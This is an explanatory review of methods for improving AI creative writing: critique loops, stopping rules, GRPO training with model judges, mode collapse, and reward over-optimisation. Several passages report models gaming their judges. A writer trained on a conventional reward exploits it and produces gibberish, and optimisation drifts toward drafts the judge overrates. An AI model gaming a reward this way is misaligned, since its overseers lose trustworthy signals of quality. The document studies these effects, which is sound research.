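The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Sonnet 4, a stronger model than Haiku, judged both the drafts inside the loop and the final results, so Autoreason had optimised its drafts for the same judge that scored them. When SHL0MS used Haiku as the judge inside the loop instead, Autoreason averaged 20.7 out of 28 against 18.3 for the unrevised draft, but the whole lead came from one task. It tied on another and lost on the third, although SHL0MS counts two wins. Length may also have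 helped. Autoreason's documents grew while those from the ordinary loops shrank, so a judge that favoured length alone would also have put Autoreason first.

SHL0MS checked for a length effect on one task with Sonnet 4 by cutting all the documents to 1,465 words. Autoreason still beat three of the other loops by seven votes to none, but it lost to the loop that made minimal changes by six votes to one.

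With Sonnet 4.6 on the open-ended design task, Autoreason ran for 50 passes without stopping, and all seven judges on the final panel ranked its document last, behind those from much simpler loops. The judges inside the loop had preferred the new versions, usually the synthesis. The incumbent won only 12% of the passes, compared with the 40% expected from random ranking. SHL0MS then required a challenger to win by at least two points. The loop stopped after 15 passes, but its document scored only 23 out of 49, against 43 for critique and revise.

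The startup pitch gave the opposite result. The task had a 500-word limit and eight fixed facts, and Autoreason stopped after ten passes and came first. It won narrowly, with three of the seven judges ranking it first, and its pitch was 132 words over the limit.

SHL0MS concludes that constraints stop a strong model from drifting. That is plausible, but the pitch and the design document differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the same task with and without the constraints. The constraints also didn't reliably make the loop stop. None of five separate runs of the policy memo with Sonnet 4.6 stopped within 25 passes. The best of those runs scored 31, the same as the memo's score in the main results, so the memo's win there may come from a run selected for its score.

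The most direct evidence for stopping early comes from a marketing plan that Sonnet 4 wrote. The incumbent won its second pass in a row at pass 15, but SHL0MS let the loop continue. Seven judges then preferred the draft from pass 15 to the one from pass 25 by six votes to one. This is a single run, and the judges were seven calls to one model.

Stopping a simple critique-and-revise loop early may work as well as Autoreason. Autoreason makes about six calls per pass, so SHL0MS also ran critique and revise for 90 passes on the marketing plan to match the number of calls. The 90-pass version scored 11 out of 21 and Autoreason scored 15, but the 15-pass version scored 16. When every method had only one pass, the harsh critic averaged 29.0 out of 35 and critique and revise averaged 28.4, well ahead of Autoreason's 22.2. A single round of harsh criticism therefore seems worthwhile, and most of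 the harm seems to come from repeating it.

All of this evidence comes from eight writing tasks, each for a business document. A model can probably judge whether a marketing plan is specific and internally consistent better than it can judge whether a story is moving. Models also did all the final judging. According to the paper, SHL0MS had not yet run a blind evaluation with people. A public copy of SHL0MS's repository contains materials for one, covering five tasks and three methods with coded labels, but no ratings. Nobody appears to have published results from it.

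### The "On Slop" experiment

*On Slop*, a 2026 essay by a blogger who drafts posts with Claude, describes a revision loop with a person as the final judge. A reader had complained about the prose in an earlier post, so the blogger reduced one of its paragraphs to bullet points, had a model write five new versions, and let a model judge pick the best. The winner, which opened with "Here's the puzzle" and ended with "And yet there he is," was worse than the original.

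The blogger then compared human paragraphs with model rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the model judge preferred it in 5%. According to the essay, reversing the judge's verdicts wouldn't fix this, because picking the worst of several drafts is not the reverse of picking the best. A simpler objection is that the comparison doesn't show how well the judge ranks machine-written drafts against one another, which is what a loop needs.

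So the blogger replaced the single judge with two kinds of check. A program counts words and patterns from a fixed list of signs of machine writing. A panel of critics looks for faults in the reasoning, each using a strict rubric for one kind of fault. When a critic flags a sentence, the writer gets detailed feedback and rewrites that sentence. If the rewrite raises the program's count, the loop rejects it and the writer tries again. The critics focus on fewer things as the draft improves.

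After six rounds, the critics nearly always still found something to flag, as SHL0MS would predict, but the number of serious faults was usually at or near zero. The blogger then ran a blind test on 40 paragraphs that had not been used to build the system. The loop's versions clearly beat a single rewrite by a leading model, and the blogger picked them over the human originals about half the time.

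This design directly addresses several causes of damage. A critic can answer no to "does this sentence contradict an earlier one?", whereas asking "what is wrong with this paragraph?" pushes the critic to find a fault. Rewriting one sentence at a time leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The program can reject a change without judging the prose.

It does not prevent all drift. The original paragraph argued that someone with Arnold Schwarzenegger's combination of physical discipline, charisma and political acumen should hardly exist. The revised version added real estate and business sense, which were in neither the original nor the bullet points. The addition is harmless here, but in a story the same kind of drift could introduce a new character.

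The evidence is also thin. The same blogger built the system, chose what to count as slop and judged the results, and admits recognising some of the originals. With 40 paragraphs, a result near 50% is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The blogger calls the revised prose "a bit flat" and spent about $300 in a month on the experiments. Unlike in the Autoreason tests, though, the judge was the person whose taste the loop was supposed to satisfy.

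### What critique can fix

Critique seems better at repairing a draft than at giving it new ideas. *HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers and revises them in response to a model reviewer. Across 12 papers, two or three rounds of revision raised the reviewer's clarity score by 2.1 points out of 10, but its novelty score by only 0.3.

Similarly, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that revision did not significantly change the creativity of short stories, as rated by 227 people who hadn't worked on them. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each step, and in others a separate call to GPT-4 Turbo did. Creativity did not change significantly between the draft and the second revision in either kind of chain. The model mostly paraphrased or elaborated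 on the existing text, while people more often cut or transformed parts of the story.

One of the human chains shows what a bolder revision can do. The prompt was about an AI becoming conscious, but the draft described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person kept the scene and made it the AI's first moments of awareness. The average creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75 out of 7. Only four people rated each version, so the size of the rise is unreliable, but paraphrasing would not have produced that change to the story. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may revise more boldly.

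The content of the advice matters too. In *CraftAlign*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate 304 features of a story, such as how directly it explains its themes and how neatly it ends. Their system picks up to five changes that would bring these features closer to those of human fiction, and a model rewrites the whole story with those changes. Eight people read 20 sets of five stories and picked the two in each set that seemed most like human writing.

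| Version | How often readers picked it |
|---|---|
| Story by a person | 73.8% |
| AI story rewritten with targeted advice | 45.6% |
| AI story rewritten with general instructions only | 30.6% |
| Original AI story | 24.4% |

Stories rewritten with the same number of randomly chosen instructions did about as well as the originals. So a critic that picks faults arbitrarily may achieve nothing, even if it makes many suggestions. But the readers judged whether the stories seemed human, not which ones they enjoyed.

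A critic can also help by offering a different point of view. In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a small model, each with its own persona, wrote science fiction stories of about 300 words. They commented on one another's drafts, then revised their own without seeing the others' revisions, so that the stories wouldn't become too similar. GPT-4o scored the revised stories between 3.96 and 4.04 out of 5 on five criteria, compared with 3.40 to 3.63 for stories written in one attempt. Scores for single attempts also varied about four times as much, so part of the gain may have come from avoiding very bad stories. Writing several drafts and discarding the worst might have achieved some of that.

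Another weakness of many critique studies is that the same model critiques the work and scores it. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that story scores rose after every round, with the largest rise after the first. But the model that gave the scores also wrote the critiques, and its prompt included its previous evaluation, so the scores may have risen because the writer followed its advice.

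### Critique or more drafts?

Critique is worthwhile only if it improves the work more than spending the same effort on extra drafts. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, which is enough to write six drafts and rank them in one call instead. If the judge's ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with the editor's opinion, the best-of-n formula gives an expected gain of 0.38 standard deviations of quality. Three rounds of critique would have to improve the first draft by more than that.

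Mirzaei compared repeated sampling with methods that rewrite answers, including Self-Refine, on maths problems. The tests used small open models and gave each method the same number of generated tokens. Repeated sampling, which keeps the most common answer, beat Self-Refine. With the largest model (7 billion parameters), the rewriting methods still trailed by 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points. The result doesn't transfer directly to stories, because no two openings are identical, so there is no most common answer to keep. A story project needs a judge to choose among the drafts, and a poor judge would erase much of the advantage.

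In SHL0MS's own comparison on writing, revision worked better than selection for a weak model. With Haiku as the writer, a single draft scored 11.3 out of 35, the best of six drafts scored 13.7, and Autoreason scored 22.3. With Sonnet as the writer, selection gained nothing, since a single draft scored 29.0 and the best of six scored 28.7. A typical Autoreason run makes at least 60 calls, far more than it takes to write six drafts and choose one, although SHL0MS describes the budgets as matched.

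*Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) found that, in formal mathematics, selection helped weaker models more and repeated self-refinement helped stronger ones. Autoreason's success with Haiku seems to contradict this, but Haiku had a stronger model as its judge, and its work got worse when it revised without one. Sonnet 4.6 did well with plain critique on the open-ended task, but badly overran the word limits on the shorter tasks. Today's leading models are newer than either, so they may behave more like Sonnet 4.6 and need more help with restraint than with judging.

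The two methods combine well for a story opening. The model can write six openings, a judge can pick one, and a critic can then suggest improvements for one or two rounds. Each revision should replace the current version only if judges who haven't seen the critique prefer it.

### When to stop

No single stopping rule catches every problem, but most of them are cheap enough to use together.

| Stop when | Symptom it catches | What it can miss |
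|---|---|---|
| The incumbent wins two passes in a row | Revisions no longer beat the draft | Judges that always like the newest version |
| Two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count | The edits have become cosmetic | A draft that has settled into something dull |
| Three or four rounds have passed | Diminishing returns | Damage in the first few rounds |
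| Revisions keep breaking the word limit or adding facts that aren't in the brief | The text is growing, shrinking or changing subject | Bad changes within the limits |
| The incumbent no longer beats the first draft, or the draft from three rounds ago | Slow drift, or going in circles | Drift that the judge happens to like |
| The critic finds as many faults in an opening the editor loves as in the current draft | The critic is inventing problems | Real faults that the critic doesn't look for |

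Wu and colleagues set the 2% and 3% limits for research abstracts, and a 200-word opening may need different ones. Changing one crucial word in an opening that short alters far less than 2% of the text. If the incumbent loses to an older draft, the loop should stop and return the older draft. The test of the critic needs a few openings that the editor has already praised, mixed unlabelled with the current draft.

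Cost can also decide when to stop. Hammar and colleagues treat each round as a choice between accepting the current version and paying for another attempt. In a simplified form of their rule, the loop continues only if

value of one point of quality × expected gain from another round > cost of another round

Suppose early revisions are worse than the incumbent by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Because the loop can reject bad revisions, the expected gain is still about 0.076 points. If one point is worth $20 to the magazine, the round is worth $1.53, more than its 50-cent cost. Later revisions might be worse by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected gain is then only 0.006 points, worth about 12 cents, so the loop should stop.

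This calculation assumes that the loop always keeps the better draft, which is nearly true for tested code. A noisy judge will accept some bad revisions and reject some good ones, so the real gain is smaller and the right time to stop is earlier.

A writing model should not decide on its own when to stop. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model checks its own answer and tries again only if it rates the answer wrong. The smallest model rated its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never tried again. Its scores looked respectable for the low cost of running it, and nothing in the results suggested that it had never revised an answer. A log of how many rounds each run took and which rule ended it would have shown the problem immediately.

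## Training a model on a subjective reward

Selection and revision leave the writing model unchanged, so each new story takes as much effort as the last. Training makes the model's first drafts more like the ones the judge prefers. Most of the effort comes at the start, so training mainly suits projects that need thousands of pieces for the same audience.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 10,000 prompts with eight drafts each, so one pass through the prompts takes 80,000 scores. Best-of-16 selection would use the same number of scores to produce 5,000 finished pieces. A magazine that needs one opening a week would take 96 years to use that many, so it should keep selecting. A service that writes holiday greetings might use them in a morning. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei,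 Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to write Chinese greetings because large models are too slow and expensive for heavy demand.

Reinforcement learning can only reward drafts that the model writes. If one opening in fifty has the restraint the editor likes, training can make such openings common. If none does, the model should first learn to imitate examples of good work through *supervised fine-tuning*. This step alone may bring most of the benefit. In one test, human experts judged 57.6% of the untrained model's greetings for popular occasions good enough. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 90.0%, and the best reinforcement learning run reached 95.0%.

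### One step of GRPO

The projects in this section all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. Researchers published the method in 2024 for mathematical problems. One step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of drafts for the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge scores each draft.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
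4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes likelier to write the above-average drafts and less likely to write the others.

The number from the third step is the draft's *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the model writes, and these differences were large in Landesberg's test. Subtracting the group's mean score removes them.

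Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. The first caps the change in any token's probability in each step. With a cap of 20%, making a token more than 20% likelier in one step doesn't improve the training objective any further. The second is a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started with.

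The original formula also averages over the tokens in each draft, so a long bad draft gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Li, Zhang and colleagues average over all the tokens in the group instead, to avoid favouring length.

### When the judge can't separate the drafts

Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble when the drafts are about equally good.

| Scores for four drafts | Standard deviation | Advantages |
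|---|---|---|
| 7.0, 7.1, 7.0, 6.9 | 0.07 | 0, +1.41, 0, −1.41 |
| 7, 9, 7, 5 | 1.41 | 0, +1.41, 0, −1.41 |

The first judge found almost no difference between the drafts, and might rank them differently if asked again. The second judge found one draft much better than another. Both sets of scores change the model equally strongly.

If the differences in the first row are pure noise, they push the model in a different direction for each prompt and largely cancel over thousands of prompts. The harm is mostly wasted training. A small bias does more damage. Suppose four openings are equally good, but the judge gives the longest one an extra 0.1. The scores are 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the longest and −0.58 for each of the others. This happens on every prompt where the drafts are otherwise equally good, so the model learns to write longer openings from a preference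 too slight to notice in the scores.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, which Li, Zhang and colleagues do because dividing amplifies noise in finely graded scores. The advantages in the first row then shrink to ±0.1, while those in the second become ±2. But this lets prompts with widely spread scores dominate training, even when the spread has little to do with quality.

Repeated judgements also help if their errors are independent. Suppose quality within a group has a variance of 0.25 and each judgement adds noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.45 for a single judgement and 0.71 for the average of four. In practice the gain can be much smaller. Jia and colleagues took the majority of eight votes from the judge they built for Writing-Zero, their project on training a model to write. Its accuracy on creative writing rose only from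 57.5% to 59.2%, which would be expected if the votes mostly repeated the same errors.

Another remedy is to compare drafts within the group instead of scoring them. In Writing-Zero, the program picks one draft at random as the reference, and the judge compares the others with it. A draft that wins gets an advantage of +1 and any other gets −1, with no division. The advantages are therefore full strength even when the judge can't tell the drafts apart. When Jia and colleagues used two votes per comparison, a draft that won one and lost one got −1, the same as a draft that lost both. They leave open whether it should get 0. That seems better, since a split vote suggests that the judge has no firm preference.

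The program can also skip a group. Writing-Zero skips a group of 16 if at least 13 of the results are the same, because the reference was then probably an unusually good or bad draft. This filter does not catch groups whose drafts the judge can't tell apart. If the judge tossed a coin for all 16 results, the filter would still keep the group about 98% of the time. A more direct test is to have the judge compare the highest- and lowest-scoring drafts again, in both orders, and skip the group unless the higher-scoring one wins both times. This adds two calls per group, and a coin-tossing judge would pass only a quarter of the time.

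### Writing-Zero: critique, then compare

Four designs from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu apply these choices to writing. Alibaba's Writing-Zero uses a judge that writes criteria for the request, then critiques the two drafts and scores each from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping a critique only if its verdict matched the human preference with the drafts in both orders. They then trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for giving the preferred text the higher score and −1 for the reverse. They had to stop early because the verdicts in more than 95% of the groups had become all correct or all wrong, which made those groups useless for training.

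A separate reward model scored outputs on the company's own test set. The base model scored 1.23, compared with 3.84 after training with the new judge and 2.83 after training with a conventional reward model. The conventional reward model was more accurate on pairs of creative texts, at 64.7% against 57.5%, so accuracy on a fixed test did not predict which judge would produce the better writing model. One reason is that the model trained on the conventional reward learned to exploit it and sometimes produced gibberish.

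A judge with 57.5% accuracy can still teach a model, because training adds up a weak preference over many examples, which no single selection can do. In 1,000 comparisons, the judge would be right about 575 times and wrong about 425 times, a net of 150 in the right direction. A judge that tossed a coin would typically have a net within about 30 of zero. Training also adds up any weak bias in the judge's preferences.

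The results were less dramatic when people compared the answers. Jia and colleagues also applied the method to an already fine-tuned model, and people compared its answers to 166 requests with those of two other versions. It beat the version without reinforcement learning 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times. Against the version trained on the conventional reward, it won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. These two versions also differed in both the judge and the algorithm used to train them, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

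### RLMR: taste with a constraint check

A brief usually has rules as well as a standard of taste. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, a project at Tencent, used a reward model for taste and a language model that checks whether a draft meets every stated requirement. Averaging the two would let a beautiful draft that breaks the word limit still come out ahead. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty from every draft that breaks a rule, just large enough to put all of them below the group's average:

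penalty = (n × best score among the rule-breakers + n × margin − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts and k is the number that break a rule. Suppose three lighthouse openings score 8, 7 and 4, but the first is 400 words long and the limit is 250 words. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The long opening's score drops to 4, the new average is 5, and only the opening that scored 7 is above it. Without the penalty, the long opening would have had the largest advantage.

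The penalty grows quickly when most drafts break the rules. If seven of eight openings score 7 but are too long, and the eighth is dull and scores 4 but fits the limit, the penalty is 11. The dull opening then gets an advantage of +2.65, by far the largest in the group. Until the model can follow the brief, RLMR mainly trains it to comply. If that goes on for long, it would be better to fine-tune the model on examples that meet the rules before using RLMR.

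Liao and colleagues tested several rewards on the same 32-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Writing score | Wins against answers that experts chose | Complex instructions followed | Simple checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Taste only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Checks only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
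| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on taste alone made the model worse at following instructions, partly because its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Training on checks alone made its writing worse. RLMR improved both instruction following and writing, and beat simple averaging on writing quality with three other models. Claude models judged both writing columns. The paper's text gives the taste-only model a score of 6.35 instead of 7.05, which would make RLMR's lead larger.

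The human results are harder to interpret. On 200 requests, people preferred RLMR to the taste-only model 45.5% of the time and to the averaging model 33.5% of the time. The 72.75% win rate in the abstract matches neither figure, perhaps because it leaves out ties. There is therefore stronger evidence that the check preserves instruction-following than that people prefer the writing.

### A judge that explains its preference

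In *Rewarding Creativity*, another Alibaba project, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had judged. The screenwriters had given only verdicts, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasons. They kept about 1,400 explanations whose verdict matched the screenwriter's whichever continuation was shown first. They trained a judge model on these, then on the remaining pairs and on others where several leading models agreed. The training gave more weight to confident mistakes and to correct answers the judge was unsure of, and less to pairs it already judged easily.

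The finished judge matched the screenwriters' preferences on 68.3% of 500 test pairs. It then provided the reward for training a 72-billion-parameter story model, comparing each draft with a random one from the same group, as in Writing-Zero. On 300 new prompts, human readers preferred the trained model to its fine-tuned starting point in 72.4% of cases and preferred the starting point in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%.

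Li, Lei and colleagues also trained a version with the same algorithm but a conventional reward model, and people preferred the version trained with the explaining judge 62.7% of the time. This tests the judge's effect better than Writing-Zero does, because the rest of the training stayed the same. But the conventional reward model agreed with the screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. The result therefore shows that a better judge trains a better writer, but not that the explanations made the judge better, since a stronger conventional reward model might have done as well.

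### Reward model or principles?

The greetings study compared two rewards. One was a reward model trained on preference pairs that a group of AI agents had debated and filtered. The other was a language model that was given written principles and answered only yes or no. To improve those principles, one model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, a second tried to spot them, and a third explained the second one's mistakes. The table shows how often human experts judged the greetings good enough.

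| Training | Popular occasions | Ordinary occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the principles | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| The principles, without fine-tuning | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The principle-guided judge and the reward model look about equal in the quality of the greetings they produce, although Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge's are better. The judge's best result is 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points above the reward model's. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per model, and a gap of 1.2 points in a sample that size could easily be due to chance. When both methods started from the fine-tuned model, the reward model did slightly better.

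The principle-guided judge needed far less data preparation and worked without fine-tuning, whereas training with the reward model did not converge without fine-tuning. This is a good reason to choose the judge for a project with few examples and an editor who can state her principles.

A yes/no judge becomes less informative as the model improves. If 95% of greetings pass, all eight in a group will pass about two-thirds of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. In a group with a single failure, that greeting gets an advantage of −2.65, a heavy penalty if the judge was wrong. Raising the standard or switching to comparisons would give the model something to learn from again.

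### Painting with code

*Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes training a language model to write programs that paint watercolours. Narreddi, who is a designer, and Cameron Franz gave a Qwen model prompts such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour". A program ran the model's code and saved the picture, a judge assessed it, and GRPO updated the model.

The first reward added up nine signals, including code length and scores for aesthetics, technique and depth. It levelled off at about 0.65, and every picture was the same flat flower with five rounded petals. Five of the nine signals correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so the reward in effect counted much the same judgement five times. The length signal made up about a third of the reward, but the model had satisfied it by step 30, and after that the signal no longer distinguished one picture from another.

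Narreddi then rated 1,664 generated images as "love", "okay" or "nope" and used them to build a pool of 581 reference paintings, including 117 rated "love". For the new reward, the judge compares each picture with two random paintings from the pool, and the picture's share of wins makes up 60% of the score. A published model of human image preferences contributes 30%, and two simple checks on the code contribute the remaining 10%. The training reward passed 0.65 three times faster and kept rising, while the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000.

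The two curves measure different things, so reaching 0.65 sooner on the new scale doesn't prove that the pictures were better. A blind comparison of pictures from the two runs would be better evidence. The diagnosis is still convincing because it explains why the model stopped learning from the first reward. Anyone can repeat it by checking how the parts of a reward correlate before training on them.

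The random references also add some noise. A picture that would beat 60% of the pool wins both comparisons 36% of the time and loses both 16% of the time. Since each picture is compared with a different pair, it can do well in its group because its references were weak. Using one random pair for the whole group would remove most of this luck without adding comparisons. A fixed pool also becomes less useful once the model beats nearly every painting in it, because the comparisons no longer separate good pictures from better ones. Writing-Zero avoids this by taking references from the model's own latest drafts, but it then lacks the link to a person's taste that Narreddi's ratings provided.

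### Why training narrows the range

Narreddi's identical flowers are an example of *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps producing a few typical outputs although it could produce many others. Reward maximisation encourages this. If one kind of opening always scores slightly higher than the rest, the model gets the highest average reward by using only that kind. Only the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, limits this.

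Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences make the narrowing worse, because people tend to favour familiar text. They treat the reward as true quality plus α times the log of the text's probability under the original model, where α measures the taste for the typical. If β is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal policy is

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

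Suppose three openings are equally good, and the original model writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is three times β, then γ is 4, and training changes the shares to 87%, 11% and 2%. This has the same effect as lowering the original model's temperature to 0.25, except that the change is built into the model. The first opening gains share only because it was already the most common.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had been rated equally correct. People rated the more typical answer as more helpful, which gave an α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These were general answers, not fiction. An editor who likes surprises could have an α below zero, in which case training on her choices would spread the probabilities out. This is another reason to train on the target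 evaluator's choices instead of a general preference dataset.

Fine-tuning on examples also makes a model's writing less varied. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of a model's poems after each stage of training, on a scale with a maximum of 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on examples cut this to 20.8%, and preference training cut it further, to 10.8%. More than two-thirds of the loss came before preference training, so a preference for typical text can't explain that part.

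In experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, plain GRPO cut the average number of distinct answers a small Llama model gave to the same prompt from 5.28 to 2.08. Best-of-n selection after training then gains less, because the drafts are more alike. Training itself can also stall. *PRISM* (2026) explains that once a model's drafts are all variants of one solution, the reward can only choose between those variants.

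### Measuring variety

Most studies measure variety with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The similarity of two texts is 1 when their embeddings point the same way, and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching between models may add less variety than one would hope. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

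Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity of 0.8 looked so high because Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Answers to the same request are bound to be more alike. Even when two such answers expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

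Some of the effect remains after this correction, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% used a river. But a river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and nobody knows how many people would also choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people for answers to find out, but suspected that most of those answers came from language models. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

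For a story project, it is more useful to count ideas than to calculate similarities. Someone reads 50 openings for the same brief and labels what happens in each. If 40 have the narrator climbing the lighthouse stairs, 5 begin with a storm and 5 with a letter, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The *effective number* of ideas is

exp(−Σ share × ln(share))

which gives 1.9 here. Three equally common ideas would give 3. Doing the same with openings by human writers for the same brief would provide the baseline that the published studies lack.

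### Restoring variety

The easiest remedy for repetitive output is to change the prompt. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for five responses, each with a probability, instead of one. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked to "write a story" will most typically give the most typical story, but even the most typical reply to a request for a distribution has to contain several. Given the opening words "Without a goodbye," a model with an ordinary prompt wrote three stories in a row about a woman called Elara who leaves her partner. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

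On the poems, this method kept variety at around 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary prompt. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

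For jokes, almost all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, though that test included many short factual lists. Asking for the probabilities seems to help more with stories and poems, and takes almost no effort to try. Each of the five drafts may be slightly worse, particularly from a small model.

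Rewording the request can also make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most models would write. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Embedding measures of variety rose sharply, so much of the new variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

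Training can also reward variety directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues multiply each draft's quality score by the share of other drafts in its group that differ from it in meaning. Suppose two of four openings share an idea and score 8, while the other two are distinct and score 7 and 5. The matching pair drops to 8 × 2/3 = 5.3, and the distinct openings keep their scores. The better distinct opening now ranks first, while the weaker one still ranks last. The scores have to be positive, since multiplying a negative score by a fraction would raise it and reward repetition.

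Li, Zhang and colleagues call this method DARLING. With it, the small Llama model gave 5.49 distinct answers, slightly more than before training and far more than the 2.08 from plain GRPO. Its rating on a creative writing benchmark also rose to 905, against 659 for plain GRPO. They credit the wider exploration, but DARLING also dropped plain GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may account for part of the gain. A language model did all the judging.

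*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) is stricter and rewards a draft for variety only if its quality passes a threshold. During training, the model writes six drafts under the labels "role 1" to "role 6", and each draft's reward depends on its distance from the most similar of the other five. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different answers, compared with 18 before training. Without a label, the model returns to its normal behaviour, which is useful when a user wants just one good answer.

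The threshold is lenient. It is the lowest score among five drafts by the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their average and best scores. That keeps out nonsense, but an editor would probably reject many drafts that pass. A magazine could instead set the threshold at the score above which its editor usually keeps a draft.

Whichever remedy a project chooses, it should track variety from the start of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends monitoring the randomness of the model's word choices, the share of phrases that are unique, and the spread of the rewards. If all three fall together, the model is collapsing. The spread of rewards is especially important because similar drafts bring back the problem with GRPO's division. The judge's noise then accounts for most of the differences between scores, but GRPO still scales them up to full strength, so the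 model keeps changing as fast as before while learning almost nothing about quality. At that point, returning to an earlier saved version of the model is better than training for longer.

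## How optimisation exploits a judge, and how to notice

A model trained on a judge's verdicts for long enough will usually find something the judge overrates. The harder a procedure searches, the more likely it is to find drafts that score highly because of the judge's bias. Averaging more judgements per draft can't prevent this, because it removes only the noise. It can even help an overrated draft win, because fewer ordinary drafts beat it by luck.

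### The over-optimisation curve

*Over-optimisation* is the stage at which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people, and its preferences served to train other reward models. Gao and colleagues then optimised against those models and watched what happened to the gold score. For best-of-n selection, it followed the formula

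true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the drafts that selection keeps and the drafts the model normally writes. The divergence is zero if the judge picks at random, and it grows as the winners come from a narrower slice at the top of the judge's ranking. For n drafts it is

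KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, and measures the true reward from the average draft.

| Drafts | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 |

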